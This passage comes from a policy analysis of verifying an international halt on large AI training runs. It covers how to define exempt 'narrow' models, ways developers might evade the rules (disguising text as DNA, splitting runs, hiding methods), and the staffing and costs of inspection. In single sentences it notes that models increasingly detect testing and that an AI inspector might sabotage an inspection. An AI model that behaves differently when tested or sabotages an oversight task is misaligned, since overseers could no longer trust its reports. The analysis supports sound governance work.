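Many models also fall in the approval band. *UberWeb* and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) together list at least 20 language models between 10²² and 10²⁴, counting each size of a model separately. The true number must be higher, because the two lists cover only a few developers and leave out biology models.

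A successor to Evo 2 would at least be easy to supervise. NVIDIA reports that the larger version was trained on 2,048 H100s, which is 128 times the cluster limit, so a similar run would have to happen in a monitored facility. But the applicant might be a charity with no interest in general AI. ESM3's team, for example, has moved to Biohub, a non-profit research organisation that released new open protein models in June 2026, according to Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026). To train another model of ESM3's size, Biohub would have to persuade the authority's director that protein design counts as medical technology or is otherwise safe, and it would also need both governments not to object.

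### Defining "narrow" by data

One way to define a narrow system is by its training data. For example, a 2023 White House order required developers to report on their safety measures if they used more than 10²³ operations to train a model on "primarily biological sequence data", according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. Under a halt, the type of data would be used to exempt models rather than to select them for extra scrutiny.

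The word "primarily" is the weak point, because a model could be trained mostly on biological data and still get as much language training as GPT-3. If 15% of Evo 2's training had used ordinary text, that part would have taken about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than all of GPT-3's training.

A numerical limit on code in training data would have to be very low. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests that a treaty might cap computer code at 5% of a model's training data, to keep the model from becoming good at AI research. In a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, 5% is 5 × 10²², about what it took to train all of Llama-3.2-1B, a small general language model. Scher would also require the finished model to score below some level on tests of AI research.

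A complete ban on human language and code in training data would be simpler to check. It would allow Evo 2, which was trained only on DNA, but would forbid even a harmless medical system if it was trained on doctors' notes.

A cheater could still disguise text as another kind of data. DNA's four letters can encode any document, so a file that looks like DNA could contain programming manuals. Inspectors could catch this by comparing the file with known genomes, and Evo 2's developers have published their whole dataset. A car company's private driving footage would be harder to check, because inspectors would have nothing to compare it with.

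### Defining "narrow" by architecture or output

Architecture is a worse test, because developers use the same designs for very different purposes. According to *AI for Biologists* (2026), a review of biology models, Evo learns by predicting each token from those before it. Chatbots learn the same way. ESM3 is a transformer with one special layer for the three-dimensional shape of proteins. An inspector who saw most of its code but not the data couldn't tell whether the model was meant for proteins or English.

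The draft encourages research on specific applications as long as it doesn't advance general abilities, but one project can do both. For Evo 2, a genetics model, the developers invented an architecture that processes sequences of a million tokens up to three times as fast as a highly optimised transformer, and sequences of 16,000 tokens up to 1.3 times as fast. If the gain also held for text, a legitimate genetics project would have produced the sort of improvement that the research ban is meant to prevent.

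Inspectors would also struggle to classify models by their output. Evo 2 can produce only DNA, so it can't write software, but it predicts which mutations cause disease, locates genes and writes sequences the length of a bacterial genome. Brixi and colleagues, who developed it, say they emphasised "generalist capabilities over task-specific optimization". Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* puts both Evo 2 and ESM3 in a "general-purpose" category that also contains the leading chatbots.

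Output is also easy to change after the inspectors have gone. Brixi and colleagues trained a small additional model on the numbers Evo 2 calculates internally, to classify mutations in the breast-cancer gene BRCA1. Evo 2 itself stayed the same, but the output was now a medical judgement instead of DNA. Someone whose model had secretly learned to program could make that ability usable in a similar way.

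### Defining "narrow" by measured ability

Testing what the finished model can do comes closest to measuring what the treaty is meant to limit. But by then the developer has already trained the model, and a test that doesn't find an ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it. Scher says that nobody can currently put an upper bound on what an AI can do, and that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them.

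The tests would also have to protect both sides' secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest using confidential computing, which would let both governments approve the test program without either seeing the model's weights. They expect basic versions of this soon, but warn that the tests themselves are immature.

In biology, testing can detect some gaps in a model's training data, but it has limits. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms, to make it harder to design such viruses with the model. When they then tried to make Evo 2 write proteins from human viruses, it did essentially no better than chance.

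The gap may not last, though. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* points out that people commonly fine-tune open models, and that a model may learn about one group of organisms from data on related organisms. It also says that little published work seems to directly measure dangerous abilities in biology models, although Epoch AI has catalogued more than a thousand such models. A narrow model can be dangerous within its own field, so an exemption requires judging the model's safety as well as its narrowness.

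No single test is good enough, but the data and ability tests work fairly well together for some systems. If a model was trained on no language or code and shows no skill with either, inspectors have good grounds for calling it narrow. The combination fails for any system built on a language model, because such systems have general ability by design. Medical technology is one of the draft's standard examples of an exemption, but a medical assistant that talks to patients would be among the hardest cases to judge.

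### Catching forbidden research in approved runs

Inspectors could also use approved runs to detect research done elsewhere. Scher cites Barnett's analysis of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half had taken less than eight H100-equivalents of computing capacity, or around 10²¹ FLOP, to develop. Sixteen H100s can perform that much computation in 18 hours, so a small group could develop such methods in an unmonitored private cluster.

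The group would want to use its methods in a much larger run to get their full benefit. Nearly all large clusters would be supervised, and an inspector who found an unlisted algorithm in the code would know that someone had done forbidden research, or had at least invented something without reporting it. Scher considers this kind of code review one of the most valuable ways to verify a research ban. It can't catch people who both develop and use their methods in secret data centres, but it would keep those methods off most of the world's chips.

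Better data would be much harder to spot than a new algorithm. A developer could use a strong existing model to write unusually good training examples, and the code would look ordinary. Scher proposes limits on how much AI-generated text a dataset may contain, or on which models may produce it, but says the methods for confirming which data a model was trained on need more research.

Inspectors can't read a dataset of several trillion tokens, so they would have to sample it. If they read 3,000 randomly chosen passages and found nothing forbidden, they could be about 95% confident that less than 0.1% of the passages were forbidden. In a dataset of nine trillion tokens, that could still leave almost nine billion forbidden tokens, if the passages are of similar length. The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise every forbidden passage they read, which is doubtful when a well-written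 passage is forbidden only because an AI wrote it.

### Secrets and refusals

A company that applies for approval has to show its methods and data to two governments, one of which may support its competitors. The draft tries to limit the damage with supervised access, and its testing rules deny countries access to models they didn't train. But another article requires the technical authority to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Read literally, that article would send a report on an American drug company's training code to Beijing. The drafters would have to decide which rule takes priority.

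Scher suggests that an AI could read the code and tell inspectors only whether the code breaks a rule. This would protect most secrets if both governments trusted the AI. They would need to know that it had seen all the code, that nobody could trick it, and that it wasn't trying to sabotage the inspection.

Disagreements between the inspectors may be a bigger obstacle. Krueger warns that rival governments would quarrel over permitted uses, and here either side can stop a run. A government that thinks a refusal was unfair can ask for an explanation, which the other side must provide within five days. It can then appeal to the Executive Council. The Council acts only by consensus, so the country that refused can also block the appeal. Fear of retaliation might keep refusals rare, but it might also lead each side to approve the other's doubtful projects in return for approval of its own.

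The draft's main answer is the presumption of approval, which would make refusal the exception for medical systems and other favoured uses. The draft doesn't say whether the presumption binds the two national inspectors or only the technical authority. If it binds only the authority, the inspectors keep their veto.

Scher and colleagues also want the authority to have a division that answers researchers' questions about what is allowed, which would help honest developers avoid applying for something they can't have. Scher thinks making researchers register their plans would also make it less believable when someone caught doing forbidden work claims to have misunderstood the rules, because either the authority misclassified the plan or the researcher evaded registration. He accepts that it is hard to predict where research will lead.

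### Splitting a run into legal pieces

Runs below 10²² FLOP need no report, even in a monitored data centre. A site with 100,000 H100s could finish one in under two minutes at 50% utilisation. If each run started from the previous run's final weights, a hundred of them would add up to 10²⁴ FLOP in about three hours. The draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, which might cover the whole series, but it doesn't define when one run ends and another begins.

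A rule that counted all the training a model had ever received would close this gap. Inspectors could keep a digital fingerprint of the weights at the end of each run and check for it at the start of the next. This would be easy in the approval band because the authority can already ask for copies of the model. Below the band, developers would have to report runs that the draft does not regulate. A sensible compromise would be to require this only in monitored facilities, since a private cluster of 16 chips would still need two years to complete the series.

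### Measuring how narrow a model is

Researchers could test narrowness by measuring how much of a head start a specialised model has in learning something else. The smaller version of Evo 2 would be a good subject because its weights are public. Researchers would adapt it to read ordinary text and code, then train it on both with 10²¹ FLOP. They would give the same training to an untrained model of the same design. If the two models then performed equally well, learning DNA had given Evo 2 no useful general ability. If Evo 2 did much better, a model trained without any language could still be a step towards a general one, and banning language from the training data wouldn't be enough.

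Researchers could repeat the experiment with models whose original training data was 1%, 5% or 15% text, which would show how much text an exemption could safely allow. They could also run the same test on a medical assistant to see how much general ability remained after its developers tried to specialise it.

Governments would also need to know whether inspectors can apply such a rule to people who are trying to deceive them. To test this, American and Chinese teams could separately review a set of real projects, some with text disguised as scientific data or an unlisted method hidden in the code. Because a run needs two approvals, 19% of honest projects would fail if each team wrongly refused one in ten and their mistakes were unrelated. If the teams also missed most of the deceptive projects, governments would do better to drop the exemptions above 10²⁴ FLOP and accept the loss of models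 like ESM3.

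## What verification would cost

The American and Chinese officials who review training runs would be a small part of the staff a halt needs. Governments would also have to count chips, watch buildings and install monitoring equipment. This work would continue for as long as the halt lasted, which Scher and colleagues say could be decades. The drawbacks they list include leaked secrets, losses for industry and financial markets, and the end of the American lead in AI.

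### How many sites

Pilz and Heim (2023), in *Compute at Scale*, estimated that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The estimates cover all data centres, including many that store files or host websites and contain few AI chips. They predate much of the recent building boom.

Both sizes are close to limits in the proposals for a halt. A 10-megawatt site has about a third of the chips needed to exceed a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP within a year, and *A Narrow Path* would require a licence at about 0.1 megawatts. The MIRI draft would also cover some clusters that are too small for either estimate.

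The number of chips gives a more recent figure for AI alone. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million AI chips. If each needs about a kilowatt, as an H100 does with its cooling, they draw about 20 gigawatts, as much as 2,000 sites of 10 megawatts or 200 sites of 100 megawatts. Many chips are in very large sites, so the number of AI data centres above 10 megawatts is probably well below 2,000.

Small clusters are harder to count. By Rodriguez and Cox's figures, roughly 200,000 chips are outside large data centres. A cluster above MIRI's limit needs the equivalent of at least 17 H100s, so these chips could form at most about 12,000 such clusters, or 2,000 if each had 100 chips. But a list of data centres doesn't show which ones contain AI chips, so the first search would have to cover many more buildings than the later monitoring.

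### How many inspectors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. By Pilz and Heim's estimates, doing the same at data centres would take about 670 to 2,650 inspectors for those above 10 megawatts, or 20,000 to 60,000 for all those above 0.1 megawatts.

A treaty between rivals might require watching each site around the clock, which two people can't do. Keeping one post filled day and night takes about five people, allowing for holidays and illness. With one American and one Chinese post at each site, the totals would rise to between 3,350 and 13,250 people for the larger data centres and between 100,000 and 300,000 for everything above 0.1 megawatts. Cameras and sensors could replace most of the night shifts, but only if both governments trusted them.

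The expense is trivial for a large data centre and crippling for a small one. Suppose an inspector costs $200,000 a year, including travel and housing, and an H100 costs about $31,000, as in MIRI's estimate for a cluster of 16:

| H100s at the site | Price of the chips | Yearly cost of two inspectors, as a share of that price |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | $1 million | 40% |
| 100 | $3.1 million | 13% |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 1.3% |
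| 10,000 | $310 million | 0.13% |
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 0.013% |

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* suggests that governments and companies will accept monitoring equipment only if it costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. By that standard, resident inspectors alone are too expensive for any cluster below about 130 H100s.

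The MIRI draft would avoid most of this expense by moving chips from small clusters into larger facilities. If the 200,000 scattered chips were in clusters of 32, they would require 12,500 resident inspectors at 6,250 sites. Moving them to sites of 10,000 chips would reduce that to 40 inspectors at 20 sites. The move would interrupt the owners' work and leave them dependent on somebody else's building. Chips could also disappear on the way, so inspectors would have to check the serial numbers at both ends.

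If the ceiling were high, cloud companies could do some of the verification. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system in which developers notify their government or an international body before a large training run, and the company renting out the chips confirms the notification before giving them access. The board considers this technically feasible and notes that it would spare smaller organisations. The system would be much weaker if a government and its companies cheated together, which *A system overview* assumes as the worst case.

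### Why nuclear inspectors can go home

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. In 2023 it covered about 1,300 facilities and other locations, close to the upper estimate for the number of data centres above 10 megawatts. Its safeguards department had somewhat under a thousand staff and a regular budget of roughly €150 million, or about €115,000 per site. Inspectors made around 3,000 visits and spent about 14,000 days in the field, or about 11 days per site.

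Two resident inspectors who each worked 220 days a year would spend 40 times as long at a site as IAEA inspectors do. The IAEA can manage with less time because uranium and plutonium are still there to measure on the next visit. A finished calculation leaves no such material, so inspectors who visit only periodically have to rely on equipment that records what the chips did between visits.

How often inspectors need to visit depends on the limit. A site with 100,000 H100s takes about 117 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so an inspector who visited every month and found trustworthy records could stop a forbidden run before it finished. The same site reaches MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three hours, so enforcing that limit requires continuous monitoring and someone who can cut the power the same day. An agency the size of the IAEA might be able to enforce the highest proposed limits at declared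 sites, but MIRI's would require a larger organisation or much better automatic equipment.

### The first 120 days

The MIRI draft sets a 120-day deadline for registering clusters. Inspecting every data centre above 10 megawatts in that time would require visiting 3 to 11 new sites a day. Inspecting every one above 0.1 megawatts would require 83 to 250 visits a day, or 14 to 41 on the draft's slower two-year schedule. In 2023, the IAEA made about 8 visits a day.

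If a team of four needed three days per site, including travel, it could inspect 40 sites before the deadline. Inspecting the large data centres would then take 9 to 34 teams, and inspecting the full set would take 250 to 750 teams, or 1,000 to 3,000 people. That is feasible for police forces and regulators working in their own countries. It would be much harder for foreign inspectors, who need visas, interpreters and enough technical knowledge to recognise a mislabelled chip.

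The first visits would need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could start immediately by counting the chips in declared data centres and installing security cameras to make sure nobody removes any. This would show where the chips are but not what they are computing. Chips that inspectors had found but couldn't yet check would have to stay off, so having too few inspectors would reduce the supply of AI services.

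### Waiting for the equipment

*Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) estimates that secure mechanisms inside AI chips would take two to five years to develop. Manufacturers would then have to produce the chips, and owners would have to install them. If existing chips proved too insecure to monitor, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns they might, replacing all 20.2 million at the price of an H100 would cost about $630 billion.

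Experts disagree about whether such mechanisms would work at all between hostile states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". The optimistic estimate covers developing the technology up to production at scale and presumably excludes the cost of installing it in every data centre.

Equipment that engineers can add to existing chips should arrive sooner. *A system overview* presents a draft design that aims for deployment within weeks or months, using parts that suppliers already make, such as taps on network cables. If adding this equipment cost 1% to 10% of the chips' price, the total for all existing chips would be $6 billion to $63 billion. *Verification for International AI Governance* is more cautious. It expects some agreements to work with existing hardware but others to need major investment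 in building and installing new equipment.

By late 2026 engineers had verification prototypes and pilot projects. Perrigo's August *TIME* article, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (2026), described these engineers as a small group. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* is an account by Amodo, one of the builders. Amodo was preparing a pilot that would record the traffic on a rack of H200s and rerun samples of the work. Lucid Computing, a startup, was running a test site with several racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team there had authority over the test plan and tried to defeat the checks. The team publishes its failures as well as its successes. Kimpson's test of power monitoring, published in November, used 23 hours of recordings from a single chip.

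A government that signed a treaty now would therefore have to enforce it with methods that nobody has shown to work across a whole data centre. More money might produce proven methods sooner. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support work on tools for slowing AI down. Some of the spending would be useful even without a treaty. The UN board notes that the hardware needed for verification overlaps with what companies need to protect their models from theft.

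Some uses would have to wait longer than others. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, writes that checking whether training follows agreed limits is arguably harder than confirming that chips only run permitted models. The AI Futures Project's plan starts with inference for this reason and adds training later. Chatbots could then return before researchers could train a new protein model, even though the protein model might be more valuable. Lui warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into checks that allow only inference.

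### What inspectors might learn

Inspections could expose things that companies and armies want to hide, including model weights, training methods, customers' data and how governments use AI. The UN board points out that even disclosing a data centre's location or computing capacity could reveal other strategic information.

Exempting military sites would protect their secrets, but under MIRI's limit one modest-sized exempt building could undo the ban. Under a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, governments could exempt a site with a few thousand chips, because the site would need more than a year to exceed it.

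*A system overview* proposes rerunning samples of recorded traffic in sealed rooms. No confidential data would leave the building, even in encrypted form. Inspectors would receive only a hash of the traffic and, later, a report on whether a sample breaks a rule. The hash is a short code that would change if anyone altered the data, but it doesn't reveal the contents. The remaining danger is that someone bribes or threatens the people with access, so the host could insist on inspectors from diverse backgrounds who watch one another.

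False alarms add to what an operator must disclose. A hash mismatch could result from cheating, faulty software or a memory error. *A system overview* proposes that both sides agree in advance on a series of investigations, each requiring more disclosure than the last, until they find the cause. An honest operator whose equipment often failed would therefore reveal more than one with reliable equipment. Tighter limits would make this worse, because inspectors would have to investigate smaller discrepancies.

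The UN board suggests using neutral data centres, which the parties would build and guard together, for the most sensitive checks. This would keep foreign equipment away from a company's own servers, but the company would have to send its model to a building its rivals helped design.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also warns that verification could hinder innovation and concentrate information and power. One of its safeguards is to oversee only projects that use thousands of chips. The MIRI draft would remove most of that protection because it covers laboratories with only two dozen chips.

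### Switching the chips off

If the checks aren't good enough, governments can cut the power to data centres, which Koopmanschap and Barten treat as the last resort. Verifying that the power stays off would take few people. At the IAEA's average of 11 days per site, checking seals, cameras and meters at every data centre above 10 megawatts would take the equivalent of 17 to 66 full-time inspectors. It would also expose almost no secrets, because inspectors don't need to know what is on a server that is switched off.

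A near-total halt would mean losing the work the chips would have done. More than a billion people use AI, and most would lose the services they rely on, apart from models small enough to run on their own hardware. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, expects in the blog post *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty signed today would probably mean shutting data centres down. On this view, better verification tools would allow governments to turn them back on.

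Revenue gives a partial measure of the loss. OpenAI's was about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to *Fortune*'s *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Aarne and colleagues estimate that secure chip mechanisms would take two to five years to be ready. A shutdown of that length would cost OpenAI $100 billion to $250 billion in sales, even if its revenue would otherwise have stayed flat. The optimistic estimate for developing verification hardware is "tens of millions" of dollars, less than the roughly $137 million OpenAI takes in on an average day. Governments that think they may want a halt therefore have a strong reason to pay for the equipment now.

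The figure is too low in that it leaves out OpenAI's competitors, the many people who use AI for free, and whatever customers gain beyond the price they pay. It is also too high in that it counts revenue rather than profit. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, published by The Next Web in November 2026, reported an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, more than the quarter's sales. The economy would also save the electricity and labour that the services use.

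Idle chips would also lose value. If chips last four years, each idle year would waste about a quarter of their price, or up to $160 billion for the world's stock. Part of this loss overlaps with the lost revenue, since companies use that revenue to pay for the chips.

Inspectors are cheap compared with losses of this size. Employing 60,000 inspectors at $200,000 each would cost $12 billion a year, about a quarter of OpenAI's revenue. Only staffing every site above 0.1 megawatts around the clock, which could take as many as 300,000 people, would cost more than OpenAI's entire revenue. A government would find it harder to recruit that many skilled people whom both countries trusted than to pay them.

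Governments could also shut down just the small clusters and send inspectors to the large sites. This would remove only about 1% of the world's AI computing power, but the loss would fall on universities and small companies, which would give up their own machines while the largest firms carried on. Moving the chips from those machines to monitored sites would give universities and small companies back some of what they had lost.

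### Which costs rise as the floor falls

The three kinds of halt would divide these costs differently:

| Cost | Ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP | MIRI draft | Removing the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | Large data centres | Every cluster above 16 H100s, until owners move the small ones | Every site at first, then only factories that stay open |
| Inspectors | Regular visits may be enough at most sites | Constant monitoring, with inspectors at hand | A large search, then a small staff |
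| New equipment | Needed, but can miss a fairly large share of the work | Needed, and must miss almost nothing | None for monitoring AI use |
| Secrets | Mainly those of large companies and states | Also those of universities and small firms | Mainly production and sales records |
| Lost use | The largest new models | Most new general models of 2025's size and above | Most existing services as well |

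A lower limit means more sites and, until owners have moved their chips, more inspectors. Even after the chips have moved, lowering the limit requires greater speed and accuracy and increases the value lost by not training new models.

Developing a network tap or a power monitor costs about the same whatever limit a halt sets. Any halt that leaves the largest data centres running also requires guards there and puts their owners' secrets at risk. Governments that remove the chips avoid these expenses and risks, but they lose the data centres' services permanently, rather than only until the monitoring equipment is ready.

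A lower limit wouldn't make a shutdown more expensive either, but it would make one more likely. If inspectors could account for only 95% of the work at a site with 100,000 H100s, the site could keep serving customers under a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP but would have to shut down under MIRI's limit.
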